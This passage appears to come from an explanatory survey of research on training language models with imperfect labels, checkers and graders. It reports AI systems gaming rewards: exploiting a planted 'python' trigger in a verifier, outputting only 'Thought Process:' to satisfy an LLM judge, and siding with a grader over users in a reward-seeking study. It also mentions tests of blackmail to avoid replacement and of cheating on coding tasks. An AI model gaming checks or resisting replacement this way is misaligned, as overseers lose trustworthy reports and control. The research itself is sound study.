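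Clymer and colleagues also wrote tests in which following the instruction conflicted with what a typical person would do. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks, written without capital letters, but offers $100 for an answer in capitals. On tests like this, the reward models often scored the answer that earned the money higher. They also scored accurate answers higher when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and favoured answers that reflected common human misconceptions.

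A much simpler rule, which always chooses the response that the pretrained model predicts better, agreed with the trained model on 70% of test examples, while the trained model was right on only 66%. Larger models did better on datasets that merely looked unlike the training data, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose a wrong rule. Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the most difficult pairs into a benchmark and tried seven training methods on it. Even the best method was close to chance or worse on six of the 15.

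These were 2023 models, but the problem is general. It is a form of goal misgeneralisation, as with the agents that ran past the coin. Leaving hard cases out of the training data removes wrong labels, but it can also remove the examples that would distinguish the intended rule from others that fit the easy cases equally well. In the SmartVault example, the human simulator and the direct translator both fit the easy cases.

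### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Later experiments also cast doubt on how far accuracy itself carries over. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models to six sets of questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, so that

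P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one point higher, the chance is 73%.

Kordi and colleagues divided each set of questions into ten groups by difficulty and fine-tuned models on one group at a time. The models improved most on groups similar in difficulty to the one they were trained on. The improvement shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before fine-tuning. In one set, each group had only about 117 questions, so repeated training on so little data may have caused part of the decline.

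The difficulty scores were only weakly related to school grade and the other human measures. This could explain much of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues, because a set of questions that people find easy will include many that models find hard. For a developer with unreliable labellers, difficulty for people matters more, since it determines which labels are likely to be wrong. The newer results therefore don't rule out labelling only questions that people find easy, but they suggest that some of those questions should be hard for the model.

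Whether training on easy cases improves results on harder ones also depends on the training method. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy planning tasks improved results on harder ones with every method tested except ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that needs answers for only 10% of its data, all of them easy examples. The method improved a Qwen maths model by 12.1%, more than the supervised methods it was compared with.

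Other reinforcement learning experiments favour hard tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), a small model scored 8.7 points higher in a simulated household after training on hard tasks than after training on easy ones, though in most cases easy tasks followed by hard ones worked best. *POPE* (2026) mixed 256 easy maths problems with 256 hard ones. A model trained on the mix improved faster on the hard problems at first than one trained on the hard problems alone, but ended up solving fewer of them. Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success to learn from, and practice on easy problems did not make successes on the hard ones more likely.

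### Labels chosen for coherence

Pretrained models already contain a lot of information about truth and correctness, so a developer could try to do without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels where a pretrained model can easily predict each label from the others.

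Suppose the inputs are solutions to maths problems, and each needs the label "True" or "False". ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled solutions, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and calculates a score:

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. If the labels follow a rule the model recognises, such as correctness, each label is easy to predict from the rest. Three labels with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 add −0.43 to the sum, while three with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 add −2.8.

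The labels would also be easy to predict if every solution were labelled "True". ICM therefore subtracts points for contradictions, such as labelling two solutions to the same problem "True" when their final answers differ. For comparisons between responses, it counts a contradiction if the labels say that A is better than B and B is better than A.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

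1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. It looks for contradictions and changes the labels involved if that raises the score.
4. It keeps the new set if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it sometimes keeps the new set anyway.
5. It returns to step 2, and may pick an example that already has a label.

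Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape its random starting labels. With the team's settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and about 21% at the thousandth. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy was only moderately lower.

### How ICM compares with human labels

Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked about as well as the official ones for judging maths solutions and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because labels that followed popular belief could also have been coherent.

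ICM also beat paid workers' labels at predicting which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless. The correct answer in that test was the majority vote of four people, while each training label came from one person. ICM may have done better partly because its labels were less affected by individual workers' quirks, which is different from surpassing human judgement. Another test was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a model was right 80% of the time whether it used ICM's labels or correct ones.

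The method also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 6,000 comparisons from the data behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained a reward model on them, and used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The final reward model scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with it won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled reward model, according to a third reward model.

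ICM's mistakes did less harm than random ones. When Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels to match ICM's error rate, models trained on the flipped labels did worse than models trained on ICM's. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, people's mistakes did more harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better than the flipped ones do. If so, some of ICM's mistakes may be ones the model would have made anyway.

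ICM can't find a labelling rule unless something leads the model to it. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM replaces the human labeller's rule with the one the model is most likely to apply, so it works only if that is also the intended rule.

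### Testing both approaches on harder data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that learn from easy labels and methods that use no labels. In one easy-to-hard method, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations for simple statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to judge much harder claims. Like a trust function, the probe relies on the signs of a true answer being the same for easy and hard questions.

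The label-free methods included contrast-consistent search, which dates from 2022. It takes a question with the answer "yes" and the same question with the answer "no", and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. With p₊ for the "yes" version and p₋ for the "no" version, the loss is

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The loss is low when the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. But a probe can also get a low loss by detecting some property other than truth that exactly one of the two versions has. For example, if the prompt mentions a character who thinks the answer is "yes", a probe that detects agreement with the character will have an equally low loss.

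Canavan and colleagues added irrelevant features of this kind to maths problems. When the prompt described a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The team suggests that a person's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

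Real text gave similar results. When the researchers asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, the answers from every method except one that combined many probes matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. That method made a similar mistake on online comments, where most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexually explicit content.

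The team also varied the mix of examples. A developer who wants to detect malicious computer commands will have plenty of harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons did well. It had a 0.87 chance of ranking a safe sequence above a malicious one with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 0.5, and no other method exceeded 0.75. But on maths problems, some label-free probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong.

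Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but every method they tested was about as confident about the opinions, or more confident. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the work, adds that one method labelled every politically liberal answer as correct.

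No method worked reliably on any of the three problems. Combining label-free learning with easy labels helped in some cases, as did combining many probes. Instead of ICM, the researchers tested a method that needs less compute and repeatedly puts a model's own labels back into its prompt. They also left out methods that fine-tune the whole model, and some of their mixtures were artificial. But they point out that such failures could easily go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare against.

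### Learning from a checker that makes mistakes

In a common version of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the checker gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If the checker accepts two attempts out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Accepted attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and rejected ones −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

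Checkers also make mistakes. Let *a* be the chance that the checker rejects a correct answer and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Correct answers then earn 1 − *a* on average and wrong answers earn *b*, and the difference is

J = 1 − a − b

Random errors weaken the signal without reversing it as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, as in Natarajan's analysis of mislabelled classes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduces *J* to 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Other models were less robust, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

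Errors that a model can trigger are far more damaging. In experiments described by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues gave a checker for arithmetic problems a flaw, so that the word "python" made it accept wrong answers. The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When a flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. As in Yudkowsky's argument about human raters, training for reward can make a trigger that is rare at first appear in nearly all of the model's answers.

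This also happens with flaws that nobody planted. Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it accepted empty phrases that sound like the start of an argument. After training, 94% of the answers were just "Thought Process:". Programs that compare final answers tend to reject correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 answers that such a program had rejected, 38.5% were correct, often in an unexpected format. Unit tests tend to accept wrong solutions. An automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of programming tasks.

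### Gains from random rewards

If the rewards are coin tosses, *J* is zero and they contain no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues nevertheless found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards improved some models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 maths problems rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones, according to Gupta and Joshi. Many models from other families gained little or nothing.

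One proposed explanation is clipping, a rule that limits how much a single update can change the probability of each word. If the limit is a 20% increase, a word's probability can rise from 1% to only 1.2%, but from 90% to 100%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write, which helps if its most common approach is a good one. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code became more frequent. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's answers are. It also notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination, because the training and validation problems in the MATH dataset are very similar.

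*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect depends on the starting model and on the input. Two versions of a model changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the researchers replaced the maths questions with meaningless strings of tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string.

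A higher score after this kind of training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the checker. A fair test of a checker should compare it with random rewards, preferably on more than one family of models.

### Over-optimising a weak grader

Stories and research plans can't be checked automatically, so developers often use another model as the grader. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied what happens when that grader is weak. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A copy of each model graded its work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans, took the place of a human expert.

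Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 points for the plans. When the team trained on the weak grader's scores instead, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell, while the weak grader's continued to rise. At their best, the models trained this way gained about 3 points from the expert for the stories and 7 for the plans, or 8% and 39% of the gains from training on the expert's scores. These figures overstate how well the weak grader would work alone, because the team used the expert's scores to choose when to stop training. A developer without an expert could easily have trained past that point.

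Rewriting the grader's instructions to reflect the expert's comments recovered about 35% of the improvement for the stories but did nothing for the plans. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's written comments worked much better. The team repeated this during training so that the grader kept learning from the model's latest work. For the stories, this recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For the plans, it recovered all of the improvement with 10 times fewer. A grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores was much easier to exploit.

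The method still depends on a good labeller, although it needs less of that labeller's time. Even direct training on the expert's scores eventually made the answers repetitive, and Ye and Benton had to decide when to stop training. The experiment also can't show whether the expert was right, because success was defined by the expert's scores.

### Learning to seek reward

A model could learn each flaw in a grader separately, or it could learn to work out what the grader wants and provide it. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader wants the same thing as everyone else. Højmark and colleagues separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run and trained each to believe that its grader wanted one thing while its users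 or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

The test shows that the tendency grew during this run. The run included no safety training, so the test doesn't tell us how strong the tendency would be in a product that had such training.

Training on a greater variety of tasks can prevent this, as adding levels with the coin in new places did in CoinRun. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) uses a mathematical model of training to argue that variety can also encourage it. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

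Suppose there is enough computing power for 1,000 updates. In a single environment, all 1,000 could reinforce a trick specific to that environment. If the updates are split evenly across ten environments, only 100 could reinforce each specific trick, but all 1,000 could reinforce a general strategy of working out what the checker rewards. Sincerely trying to do what the user asked is also a general strategy, and it earns just as much reward except where the checker can be fooled. Training on a variety of environments is therefore a safer remedy when the checkers are accurate.

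### Training on documents about AI behaviour

Developers could also try to influence a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. If fine-tuning selects among characters that the model has already learned, training it on texts about well-behaved AI systems might make a good character more likely. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training on stories about misbehaving AI systems made models behave worse, and that stories about well-behaved ones could help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether such effects last through later training.

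The team started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose a good action, and another on the same number about systems that choose a bad one. The documents included invented news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. It trained a third copy on neither set. It then gave all three copies fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on maths, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

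On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good examples behaving best. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook on AI safety, and smaller overall than Tice and colleagues had found. In conversations, the two copies trained on documents usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy trained on none. The copy trained on good examples did better in a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, but the one trained on bad examples did better in a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

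The three copies had about the same average score when they acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating. On most of the conversation tests, further reinforcement learning improved behaviour more than either set of documents did. Documents on a suitable subject may therefore help even if the AI systems in them behave badly, perhaps because they make the model more likely to recognise that a situation has a moral side.

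The experiment was preliminary and used one type of document and one size of model. The documents totalled about 340 million tokens. OpenAI says this may have been too few, and also suggests introducing documents earlier in pretraining or using direct examples of good behaviour instead of fiction.
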